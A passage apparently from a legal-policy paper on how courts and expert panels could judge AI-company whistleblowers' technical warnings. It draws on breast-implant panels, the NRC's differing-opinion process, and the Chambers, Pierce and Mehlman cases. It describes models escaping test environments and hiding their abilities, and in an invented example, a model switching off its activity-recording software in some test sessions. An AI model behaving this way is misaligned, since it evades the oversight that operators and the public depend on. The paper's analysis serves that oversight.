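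By September 1996, a selection panel had found him four specialists, one each in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and toxicology. He asked them whether the published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that the implants caused the diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the specialists' conclusions. The second question is close to the one a court has to answer about a whistleblower, and his use of it shows that a judge can put such a question directly to neutral experts.

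The four experts reported in November 1998. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal evidence showed no effect on autoimmune disease. The immunologist and the rheumatologist criticised many of the studies and found no sign of a distinct illness caused by silicone. Lawyers for both sides questioned the experts in February 1999. They questioned them again on video over eight days in April, so that courts around the country could show juries the testimony without calling the experts back.

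Other independent panels later reached consistent conclusions, and early signs suggested that the report encouraged many of the remaining cases to settle. But the process took about three years, and technicians were still editing the videos in March 2001. The process cost almost $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the four experts.

A $2 million panel of neutral experts costs about $75 per case when spread over 27,000 cases. An engineer's retaliation claim is a single case, with no others to share the cost, and much of the dispute is about what she herself knew. Hooper and colleagues advise judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases.

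A judge in Oregon, Robert Jones, managed with much less. He had to decide whether the women's experts could testify in about 70 implant cases, so he appointed four technical advisers. They reported in about four months, at a total cost of roughly $76,000. One adviser on similar terms might cost about $20,000 in 1996 money, a modest sum in a dispute like Walter Tamosaitis's, which settled for $4.1 million.

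Three of the Oregon advisers found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used reasoning and methods normal in their field. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, on other grounds. In a retaliation case, the employee needs to show only that a competent specialist could hold her belief, and the fourth adviser's opinion could have been enough to show that.

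### The science court

In the 1960s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a permanent body for technical disputes, later known as the science court. In 1976 a task force advising President Ford recommended testing the idea. Scientists from neighbouring fields would sit as judges while advocates for each side presented evidence and cross-examined each other. The judges would then publish findings of fact and leave policy to elected officials.

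Nobody built the science court. Critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values, and feared that a formal verdict would make an uncertain question look settled. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to end a fight over a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the utilities never agreed on terms.

A neutral expert in a retaliation case would face a smaller version of the same problem. The expert might estimate that a model had a two percent chance of escaping. Whether that is enough for a reasonable person to raise the alarm is partly a question of values, and a judge should not let the expert answer it.

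### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States. An NRC employee who thinks an established agency position is wrong can file a formal "differing professional opinion". A separate process, called non-concurrence, covers positions still in draft. The table gives the stages and time limits from the agency's directive (NRC, 2023).

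| Stage | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager and the director of the enforcement office | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal solution | The employee and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The programme manager, the enforcement director, the deciding official and the employee | 10 |
| Panel report | Normally three agency specialists | 75 |
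| Decision | Normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 |
| Filing an appeal | The employee | 15 |
| Decision on appeal | The agency's executive director or, for some offices, the commissioners | 60 |

The employee first discusses the problem with supervisors, unless something prevents it. The employee then has to identify the agency's position in a written submission, explain what is wrong with it, and describe what could happen if the agency does not change it. The employee can also rank preferred panel members, and one of the three members normally comes from that list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office. No member should have authority over the employee and, where possible, none should have helped form the disputed position.

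The panel meets the employee and tries to agree on a short summary of the issues, so that it answers the question the employee raised. It can interview people, read records and consult outside specialists, for example at a national laboratory. Under the directive, the panel is to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. Its report contains conclusions and recommendations, which do not bind the deciding official. An employee who appeals is supposed to point to technical flaws in the decision. The executive director does not have to convene a new panel for the appeal, and the employee cannot appeal further. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

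The panel assesses whether the employee is right, which is a harder question than whether the concern was reasonable. The directive forbids reprisal for taking part in the procedure, whatever the panel concludes. In return, the employee must carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees.

We can learn little from published figures about how often employees succeed. According to the NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 differing opinions since 2004, which led to 24 decisions and one withdrawal. The agency did not report how many of the decisions changed its position. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. Eight of them considered their panel knowledgeable, independent and impartial, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey excluded filers who had left the agency, and they may have been the least satisfied.

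Colleagues who had never used the procedure were more wary. In an agency-wide survey, 18 percent of staff worried that it could affect their careers and 46 percent were unsure. A later internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes and sorted them into 24 categories, including reviewers' independence and objectivity. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others.

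A dispute about the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows why slow reviews matter. Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making* that an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test, and the owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only one of its two generators. The agency approved, and staff filed differing opinions. A review that takes 135 business days, or more than six months, would finish too late to affect a 62-day permission.

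In March 2026 the agency cut the target for a decision from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) explains that a new screening tool ranks each case by its importance to safety, and that reviewers now put their other work aside. Employees use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer. The agency had tested the new approach on two non-concurrence cases, which took 7.5 business days on average, but Nuclear News mentions no test on a differing professional opinion. Even 21 business days, a little over four weeks, would be fast enough to matter before many AI releases. It is still unclear whether a panel can settle a hard technical dispute in that time.

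Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for a government-run AI project. It would have to resolve disagreements, not just record them, and a surrogate could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, which the NRC also allows. The NRC's specialists judge other organisations' reactors and don't profit when a plant keeps running. A private AI company could copy the procedure, but its panel members might own shares whose value depends on the release, and the deciding official might have promised investors a release date. The company would therefore need at least one panel member from outside.

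### Asking an outsider before reporting

Employees of AI companies have asked for an outside body of this kind. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that 11 came from OpenAI and that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Among other things, they asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators, and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

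The letter did not name that organisation or say what it should do with a concern. Outsiders also struggled to find out what channels the companies already offered. In July 2025, the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) complained that OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have published its whistleblowing policy.

AIWI runs a free service called Third Opinion, which offers part of what the letter asked for. An employee submits a question through an anonymous online form, leaving out confidential information and anything that would identify her or her company. AIWI's staff help her refine it, and they recruit experts separately for each question. She can suggest or veto experts. The experts must agree to keep the question confidential, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* excludes anyone with a meaningful involvement in an organisation related to the employee's. AIWI passes their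 answers back, relays any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. The exchange can take several weeks.

The service can include a Delphi round if time allows, according to its announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*. In a Delphi round, experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. This lets them learn from each other with less pressure to agree with the most famous person in the group.

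The experts never see the evidence, so the engineer with the worrying logs could not send them those logs. She could ask how often models probe the boundaries of a test environment, which patterns would be alarming, and which innocent explanations she should rule out. She would then have to apply the answers herself. This is useful, especially for someone whose colleagues all have a stake in the release, but a general answer can easily miss the detail that matters. For example, if her logging tool is faulty and she doesn't know it, the experts cannot notice the fault.

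A court would probably not accept the experts' answers as proof of danger, because the company could not cross-examine anonymous people who had never seen the model. Her lawyer could still offer the answers to show what she knew when she made her report. That would help the court assess whether she was sincere. It would also matter for the objective part of the test, because what the experts told her would be among the facts given to the disinterested observer.

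The same reasoning applies if the experts told her that such logs were nearly always harmless and she reported the danger anyway. The company would want the jury to know. *Launching Third Opinion* concedes that a court might force the service to hand over conversations it had not yet deleted. Deletion protects her privacy, but it also destroys any answer that would help her case unless she keeps a copy. AIWI is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so asking it a question is probably not a protected disclosure under SB 53 or the AWPA.

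AIWI now also offers, where the law permits, to introduce its experts to the legal organisations that later advise an employee. Those experts could then see confidential evidence under legal privilege, and one might eventually testify. But by then the expert would be working with the employee's side, and the company could fairly treat the expert as a party's witness.

### The shortage of neutral people

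Every version of this idea needs specialists who understand advanced AI and have nothing to gain from the result. Many of the most knowledgeable people work for the developers. Their pay often includes shares, which can give them a financial stake in a company even after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. A former colleague with similar holdings could hardly serve as a neutral expert in a case against OpenAI.

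Employees of a competitor might welcome a ruling that embarrassed a rival, or fear one that encouraged their own colleagues to complain. Researchers at independent safety organisations may own no shares, but some chose the work because they believe advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and some of their funders agree. A company's lawyer would raise those beliefs as a source of bias.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest, but the breast implant panel shows how it can fail. While serving, one of the four experts asked a manufacturer for money to support a medical conference unrelated to implants. Under the screening form, panel members were supposed to report new conflicts to the selection panel, but that panel had since dissolved. The women's lawyers found out about the request and asked Pointer to remove the expert and withdraw the joint report. He refused, finding the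 expert's work unbiased and the instructions ambiguous, but he let the lawyers cross-examine at length about the contacts. Hooper and colleagues recommend defining conflicts precisely, because scientists and lawyers recognise different standards, and giving experts somewhere to report new ones. For an AI case, the form should cover shares, job offers, research grants, free computing time, and public statements about the company.

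Disclosure tells the court about a bias but doesn't remove it. A mixed panel is meant to balance biases. The engineer could nominate one member, the company another, and the judge could choose a chair from outside the industry. The first two might just repeat what their nominators wanted to hear, in which case the court would pay three experts and get only one independent opinion. Even so, each member could stop the others from overlooking evidence, and both sides would have less reason to call the panel rigged.

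Some academics, who seem the obvious source of chairs, depend on AI companies for grants, computing time or part-time jobs, and many have never worked with an unreleased frontier model. A court can fix the lack of access by requiring the company to show the expert the model and the logs under a confidentiality order. If the expert's university department relies on the company's money, the court can do little except look for an expert from another department.

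Retired and former staff know how a laboratory works, including which warnings engineers normally ignore. They would need to have sold their shares, and some may still owe the company confidentiality. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in 2024 would have missed the arrival of the agents that now do much of the work inside these companies, and might misread logs that a current employee would understand immediately.

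The shortage of neutral experts is worse for some questions than for others. An experienced computer security engineer who has never worked in AI could probably say whether log entries show a real attempt to get out of a test environment, and there are many such engineers. A judge who needed to know whether a model was deliberately hiding its abilities would have far fewer people to ask, and most of them would have a possible conflict of interest to disclose.

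## Does expert disagreement defeat a concern or support it?

An AI company defending a dismissal can nearly always find specialists who think the employee exaggerated the danger, and the employee can nearly always find others who share her fear. The company will argue that this disagreement shows her concern was only an opinion, and that whistleblower law protects information about dangers, not opinions about them. She will reply that her fear cannot be unreasonable if qualified people have looked at the evidence and are afraid too.

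The company's argument has some merit. Managers have to make decisions while specialists still disagree, and if the law protected every view with some expert support, it would cover nearly every objection to nearly every release. But if the company were right, an employee would have no protection until the specialists agreed, which might happen only after an accident, when the warning would be too late to help.

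Her argument fits the usual condition for protection better, because a belief can be both reasonable and wrong. Its weakness is that many people can make the same mistake. People who fear advanced AI are also more likely to go into safety research, so the number of worried safety researchers partly reflects who chose the job.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because both sides of an expert disagreement can be reasonable, as in Aaron Killgore's dispute over the helicopter assessment. Disagreement defeats the employee's claim only where the law also requires her to show that the company's error was plain.

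### Mismanagement, lawbreaking and danger

US law protects federal employees who report gross mismanagement only if reasonable experts could not dispute that the agency was wrong. John White, an Air Force education official, lost his case because reasonable experts could disagree about the college standards he criticised.

In a footnote to the same 2004 opinion, the Federal Circuit exempted reports of lawbreaking, so disagreement among lawyers about what a statute covers does not count against the employee.

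White had not reported a danger, so the judges did not deal with such reports until four years later, in the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. She told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. The *Post* published its article on 2 December. Her supervisor restricted her contact with the press that evening and put her on leave three days later. The Department of the Interior dismissed her in July 2004 on six charges of misconduct, most of them about what she had told the reporter and the staff member.

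The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) upheld her dismissal in 2006. It applied the rule on debatable matters from White's case and called her case a "classic policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ". The board concluded that, because reasonable people could defend the budget, she had not disclosed a danger.

The Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test because the board had blended gross mismanagement and danger, which the statute lists separately. The judges recognised that any police budget leaves some risks uncovered, so almost any warning about a resulting danger can also be described as a disagreement about policy. But they did not think Congress had meant to deny protection to all such warnings. The same reasoning would help an AI engineer, because a decision to release a model also trades risks against benefits, and a company could describe almost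 any warning about a release as a disagreement over strategy.

### What replaced debatability

In place of the debatable rule, the judges listed factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific. One is how likely the harm is, and a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. Another is when the harm may occur, and harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future. The judges treated both factors as measures of how specific the danger is. They also considered the nature of the harm, which determines how substantial the danger is.

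They illustrated the line with two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment has no protection, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does. An AI employee who says her company is not doing enough about the risk of AI takeover sounds like the EPA employee, while one who says a particular model's test environment has a hole in it sounds like the engineer.

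Expert disagreement can still matter under these factors because it is evidence of how likely the harm is. If nearly every specialist thinks a harm would require a chain of improbable events, a judge may well call it speculative. But the employee no longer has to show that no reasonable person would defend the company.

The case went back to the board, whose two members rejected her claim for different reasons, and then returned to the court. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), Judge Dyk, who had also written the opinion against White, held that one of her statements to the *Post* was protected. She had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often did a patrol meant for four. The harm was serious and had already happened, and she had named its cause. Her own supervisor acknowledged that staffing changes could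 affect traffic safety. The court also counted her public safety expertise in her favour, whereas expertise had counted against the accountant in *Allen*.

In January 2011, the Merit Systems Protection Board went through the rest of Chambers's statements almost line by line and ordered the Department of the Interior to cancel her dismissal (*Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, 2011). The board protected her statement that drug dealers were taking over smaller parks because officers had moved to the monuments. It also protected her statement that officers on another parkway had ignored drunk drivers because an arrest would have taken both officers off the road. It found her prediction that the shortage would "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a national monument too speculative to protect. It also refused to protect her remark that her greatest fear was "harm or death" to a visitor.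 Her complaint about 12-hour shifts was not protected either, because she gave no example of harm they had caused.

Her most frightening statements were therefore the ones that failed. An AI engineer who writes that a model will lead to catastrophe may fare worse than one who records how often the model did something it was told not to do.

In her case, the board and the court protected only warnings about dangers that had already materialised, while people who warn about advanced AI mostly want to prevent something that has never happened. Their warnings could still qualify under the 2010 opinion, which accepts "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm" as an alternative to past harm. The opinion cites a 1992 board decision about a designer of body armour for soldiers, who had warned that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had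 been asked to design for. His warning depended on comparing a specification with the conditions soldiers would meet, and an AI evaluator can often make a similar comparison.

SB 53 and the AWPA both refer to danger and not to gross mismanagement, so the debatable rule has no obvious place in a case under either. A company might still try to invoke it through the AWPA's reference to a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Whether a response was appropriate is a management judgment, and the company would argue that reasonable managers could disagree about it.

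### Saccharin and benzene

Two New Jersey cases show how scientific controversy can affect a private employee's claim. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1980, the employee was Grace Pierce, a physician who directed research on therapeutic drugs. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and old people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The whole team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently on a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to continue with it.

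Pierce objected that the controversy over saccharin made it wrong to test the formula on children or old people. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned in June, believing the company was demoting her. She sued, and the court had to decide whether she could have a trial.

The judges used Pierce's case to create a new right in New Jersey. An employer could no longer dismiss someone for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy", which might come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or sometimes a professional code of ethics. They then ruled, by six votes to one, that this right did not protect Pierce. She had testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe, only that the question was controversial, and her lawyer did not plan to ask the jury to decide whether saccharin was safe. No patient could take the drug in a trial until the Food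 and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed Ortho's application, which the company had not yet filed. The majority wrote that "chaos would result" if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether research should continue.

Justice Pashman dissented, pointing out that Pierce had not tried to stop the project and had no power to. The company had moved her and carried on, so protecting her job would not have given her a veto. He also doubted that the FDA was an adequate safeguard, since nothing showed that it would learn of the safer alternative. The majority faulted her for relying only on the Hippocratic oath. Pashman found more detailed rules in the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's guidelines, and thought it unfair to announce a new legal test and then deny her the chance to meet it. He noted that the formula contained 44 times the concentration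 of saccharin allowed in a soft drink, and asked whether she should have waited until the first infant was in front of her.

Pashman had the stronger argument about the veto, and it applies directly to AI, where a company can reassign an engineer who won't work on a release and go ahead with it anyway. But Pierce's concession would weaken her case under almost any rule. She presented the controversy itself as the danger, when she needed to argue that the formula might hurt someone and explain why.

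Pierce's objection failed even though she was better qualified to judge the drug than anyone else on her team. Credentials had mattered in a Pennsylvania case the majority discussed, in which a steel company dismissed a salesman for calling a new product dangerous. He lost partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgments.

Myron Mehlman, a senior toxicologist at Mobil, gave a talk in Tokyo in September 1989 to managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), one of his slides gave the benzene content of regular gasoline in Japan as 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Benzene can cause leukaemia. Mehlman testified that a manager corrected him, saying the subsidiary's own gasoline contained 5.7 or 5.8 percent. Mehlman told the managers to reduce it or stop selling the gasoline. Mobil dismissed him that November,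 saying he had used company resources for his wife's publishing business. A jury rejected that explanation and awarded him about $6.9 million, including punitive damages. The trial judge set aside the verdict on his whistleblower claim, but an appeals court restored it, and the state supreme court agreed by four votes to two.

New Jersey's 1986 whistleblower statute protects an employee who objects to something she reasonably believes is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. No Japanese law limited benzene in gasoline in 1989, but the Japanese Petroleum Association, to which the subsidiary belonged, had adopted a guideline of less than five percent. The majority treated the guideline as a clear mandate because the association's members regarded it as binding and because it reflected a scientific consensus that nobody disputed at trial. When he objected, Mehlman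 did not have to know which rule the company was breaking.

The dissenters thought that Mehlman was "just like Doctor Pierce". They wrote that acceptable levels of benzene were still changing and that American companies sold gasoline with up to five percent benzene until the early 1990s. They saw no reason to treat a private association's guideline as public policy. Justice Pollock, who had written the opinion against Pierce, voted for Mehlman, while Justice Handler, who had joined that opinion, voted for a new trial.

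### What separated Pierce from Mehlman

The change in the law partly explains the different results, though the court still looked to *Pierce* to decide what counts as a clear mandate. The evidence differed more than the law did. Pierce said that saccharin was controversial, while Mehlman said that benzene was poisonous and could cite a study, American safety rules and a 1977 Mobil memorandum describing it as toxic. The gasoline was already on sale, whereas the FDA had to review Pierce's drug before any patient could take it. Mehlman also had a numerical standard for the gasoline, and Pierce had only the general words of her oath.

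Mobil's choice of defence also mattered, because it argued that its gasoline contained less than five percent benzene and did not argue that a higher level would have been safe. It therefore conceded the danger, and the dispute was over a measurement. A better-advised company might have called its own toxicologists to try to make Mehlman's concern look like Pierce's. The majority's wording would have given this approach some support, because at one point it describes the law as covering conduct that employees reasonably believe is unlawful or "indisputably dangerous". If a court took "indisputably" literally, a company could defeat most AI warnings by hiring one respectable expert to dispute them.

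New Jersey's courts have continued to ask for an objective standard. In a 2014 case, a nurse who had objected to how a nursing home handled infections won a jury verdict but lost it on appeal. The law firm Seyfarth explains that neither the nurses' code of ethics nor the employee handbook gave the court such a standard for judging the home's conduct. An AI company's safety framework should be more useful than that handbook, at least in California, where SB 53 holds large developers to their frameworks. A framework helps an employee more if it names a specific limit, like the five percent in Mehlman's case, than if it promises only "appropriate" testing, which gives her little more to rely on than the oath gave Pierce.

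### How far apart AI specialists are

The disagreement about advanced AI is much wider than the one about saccharin, and famous researchers hold positions near both ends. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and no human could stop them. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, was similarly pessimistic at the same event (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

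Some researchers are even more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the subject for many years. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

In the same week as Christiano's lectures, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI to keep improving quickly and transform society, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow.

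Surveys suggest the people in between are divided as well. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey is three years old and AI has changed enormously since, so the split may be different now. Even so, an employee who puts the risk at 10 percent is hardly eccentric.

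These figures are hard to interpret, even when they come from one person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano also told him there is a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is compatible with a 10 percent risk of takeover, since an AI system might be able to overthrow a government and not do it. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion putting the existential threat above 50 percent. A lawyer could make an employee look cautious or hysterical by choosing which of Hinton's numbers to quote.

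None of this settles much in a retaliation case, because Christiano and Kapoor disagree about how AI as a whole will develop, and neither view helps a judge decide whether a particular model at a particular company is dangerous. An employee who relied only on Christiano's forecast would resemble the Environmental Protection Agency employee in the Senate's example. The timing of the harm could also be disputed. Three years might count as the near future under *Chambers*, but the company's expert would reply that the harm is decades away or will never come. The judge would then have to take a position on one of the hardest questions in the field.

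A dispute about a test result is much narrower than one about extinction risk. Suppose a model switched off a monitoring tool during an evaluation. Researchers who disagree completely about extinction can read the same logs and agree that this happened. If they disagree about why, someone can change the instructions and run the test again, which isn't possible with a forecast about the next ten years.

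The two kinds of dispute affect each other. Someone who expects a takeover soon may see the switched-off tool as an early sign of it, while someone who doesn't may see an ordinary bug. A lawyer can separate the disputes by asking an expert witness first what the model did, then what probably caused it, and then what it might lead to. Two experts may well agree on all but the last answer, and the judge would learn far more from that than from hearing that the field is divided.

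### An invented example: 12 sessions in 400

This case and its numbers are invented. An evaluator at an AI company runs a new model through 400 test sessions. The model has been told never to switch off the software that records its actions, but it does so in 12 sessions. A colleague repeats the test and finds only 2 cases in 400. The company plans to release the model the next week to customers who run water-treatment plants. The evaluator reports both results to a manager, says that the model is dangerous, and loses her job. Among specialists who see both sets of results, 30 percent think the results show a serious danger and 70 percent do not.

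The rates in the two runs were 3 percent and 0.5 percent. If the true rate were the same in both, a gap this large would occur by chance only slightly more than 1 percent of the time. So something probably differed between the tests, such as the instructions or the version of the model, and the company could look for it. Even the lower rate may not be reassuring, because it would mean the model worked unrecorded about 500 times in 100,000 sessions.

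Suppose also that the company has promised in its published safety framework not to release a model that switches off its monitoring in more than 1 percent of test sessions. The table shows how she would probably fare under each rule if they all applied to her.

| Rule | What matters | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross mismanagement (*White*) | Whether reasonable people could defend the release | She loses, because most specialists see no serious danger |
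| Suspected breach of law | Whether she could reasonably believe that the model exceeded the 1 percent limit | She wins |
| Danger (*Chambers*) | How likely, how soon and how bad the harm is | She has a good chance if she explains how the harm would happen |
| Reasonable specialist (*Sylvester*) | Whether a competent evaluator could share her belief | She probably wins |
| Public policy without a clear limit (*Pierce*) | Whether she can name a specific rule or policy | She loses if she has only the controversy to rely on |
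| Public policy with a recognised limit (*Mehlman*) | Whether the limit binds the company and she could believe that the model exceeded it | She may win, though the company will dispute her count |

The 30 percent figure badly weakens her case under the *White* rule. Her case would probably still be weaker for the disagreement if the shares were reversed and 30 percent of specialists defended the release. The Federal Circuit did not require unanimity in White's case, but it looked for broad agreement and never said how broad.

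The same figure is almost irrelevant to the suspected breach, because the specialists gave their opinion on danger and the framework sets a limit on a rate. Her run was well above 1 percent and her colleague's was below it. The two runs combined had 14 cases in 800, or 1.75 percent. The company can argue, perhaps rightly, that the second run was better, but she could reasonably think the model had failed.

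Under *Chambers*, the release date helps her case, but she needs a stronger account of the harm, because a model that switches off its recording software has not yet hurt anybody. It would be best for her to explain what could follow, for example that the plant's staff would not see a wrong command to a chemical pump in time to reverse it. If the forbidden action had been deleting a temporary file, the same 12 sessions would hardly amount to a danger. SB 53 would be harder to satisfy than *Chambers*, since she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk.

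Under the reasonable specialist test, the 30 percent who agree with her are useful evidence, because it would be odd to call nearly a third of a profession unreasonable. The company's lawyer should ask who those specialists are. The figure means a good deal if they are 30 percent of evaluators who test this kind of model, but very little if they are 30 percent of the people who answered a safety organisation's email. An expert who explains why a 0.5 percent rate is dangerous in a water plant also helps the judge more than a hundred who give an opinion without reasons.

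The outcome could also depend on when her colleague ran the second test. A judge applying the disinterested observer test would leave it out if her colleague ran it after she made her report, but would include it if the result was already in a shared folder that she could have opened. Telling her manager about both runs was the safest course, since the company could not then accuse her of hiding the reassuring one.

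### Putting the example to a panel

Suppose the judge sends the results to a neutral panel of three specialists, drawn independently from the same field, and asks whether they show a serious danger. Each member has a 30 percent chance of saying yes. The chance that exactly two say yes is 18.9 percent (3 × 0.3² × 0.7), and the chance that all three do is 2.7 percent (0.3³). A majority would support the evaluator about 22 percent of the time.

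But the chance that all three say no is only 0.7³, or about 34 percent. In the other 66 percent of cases, at least one neutral specialist would share her belief, even though the panel would usually vote against her. A judge who reads only the majority's conclusion could miss the best evidence that her belief was reasonable.

If one panel member's agreement were enough to protect her, the result would depend heavily on the size of the panel. If only 5 percent of specialists hold a belief, a panel of three would include at least one believer about 14 percent of the time, and a panel of nine about 37 percent of the time, even though the belief is equally reasonable in both cases.

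A better approach is to ask the members whether a competent evaluator could reasonably believe that the results show a serious danger, whatever the members believe themselves. The 30 percent who share her belief would presumably say yes. Suppose half of the remaining 70 percent would also say yes, because they think she is mistaken but can see how she reached her conclusion. Each member then has a 65 percent chance of supporting her, and a majority of three would do so about 72 percent of the time, up from 22 percent with the same evidence and the same specialists.

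A larger panel would make the wording matter even more. With nine members, the chance of a majority saying she was right would be about 10 percent, and the chance of a majority saying she was reasonable would be about 83 percent. Adding experts makes the panel more likely to reflect the majority view in the field, which hurts her if they are answering the wrong question.

Members of a real panel may have trained together, read the same papers or persuaded one another, so their opinions may not be independent. If they always agreed, a panel of three would be no better than one specialist, and the chance of a majority in support and the chance of at least one supporter would both be 30 percent. A judge can reduce this problem by choosing members with different backgrounds and having them write down their answers before they meet. Members should also give their reasons, because a specialist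 who calls the evaluator's belief unreasonable may only mean that the belief was wrong.

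## Can non-specialists judge technical evidence?

In most cases a judge, an ALJ or a jury, rather than a panel of specialists, will have to work out what the logs mean from witnesses hired by each side. Supporters of screening think this asks too much of non-specialists, because an adjudicator who cannot tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one also cannot tell whether the result could have alarmed a competent person. Supporters of courts reply that the jury only has to decide whether the employee could reasonably think the model was dangerous, not whether it actually was, and that this takes much less expertise.

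The reply is partly right, but a lower standard isn't automatically easier to apply. Suppose the law treated a fear as reasonable whenever the evidence gave at least a 20 percent chance that the danger was real, and suppose a lay adjudicator's estimate of that chance could be off by up to 20 points. An adjudicator deciding whether the danger was more likely real than not could go wrong wherever the true figure was between 30 and 70 percent. Deciding whether the fear was reasonable would move that range to between zero and 40 percent, but it would be just as wide. The lower standard helps an employee with fairly strong evidence a lot, because her case becomes easy to decide. When the evidence is weak, the outcome for both the employee and the company that dismissed her still depends on how well the adjudicator understands it.

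### What judges understand

In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge who then had to apply the ruling to the same case, called judges "largely untrained in science", in a passage quoted in *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?*

For *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues telephoned a representative sample of 400 state judges and asked them to explain the ideas in the *Daubert* ruling. These included falsifiability, which means that some possible observation could show a theory to be wrong, and error rate, which is how often a method gives wrong answers. Only 5 percent of the judges clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4 percent error rate. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means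 to educate jurors*, a summary of later research, 91 percent of state trial judges in a national survey thought it was appropriate for judges to screen experts, but only 52 percent felt that their education had prepared them to do it.

These figures are alarming, but they are 25 years old and measure whether judges could explain a concept rather than the quality of their rulings. A judge who can't define falsifiability may still notice that the company's expert never opened the logs.

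Judges do a little better in newer surveys. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from an American research centre on forensic statistics, covers 164 judges in 39 states. On average, they underestimated how often most forensic methods go wrong, though by much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges with more training also reported excluding more of the evidence they saw. That might hurt an employee's case, since her expert may well be the one using a new method.

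*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, 112 of whom answered. About 38 percent of respondents had never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, and 45.5 percent said that court administrators had not offered them AI training. The survey covered use and training but not understanding, and a judge who uses a chatbot every day to find case law may not know how models are tested for dangerous behaviour.

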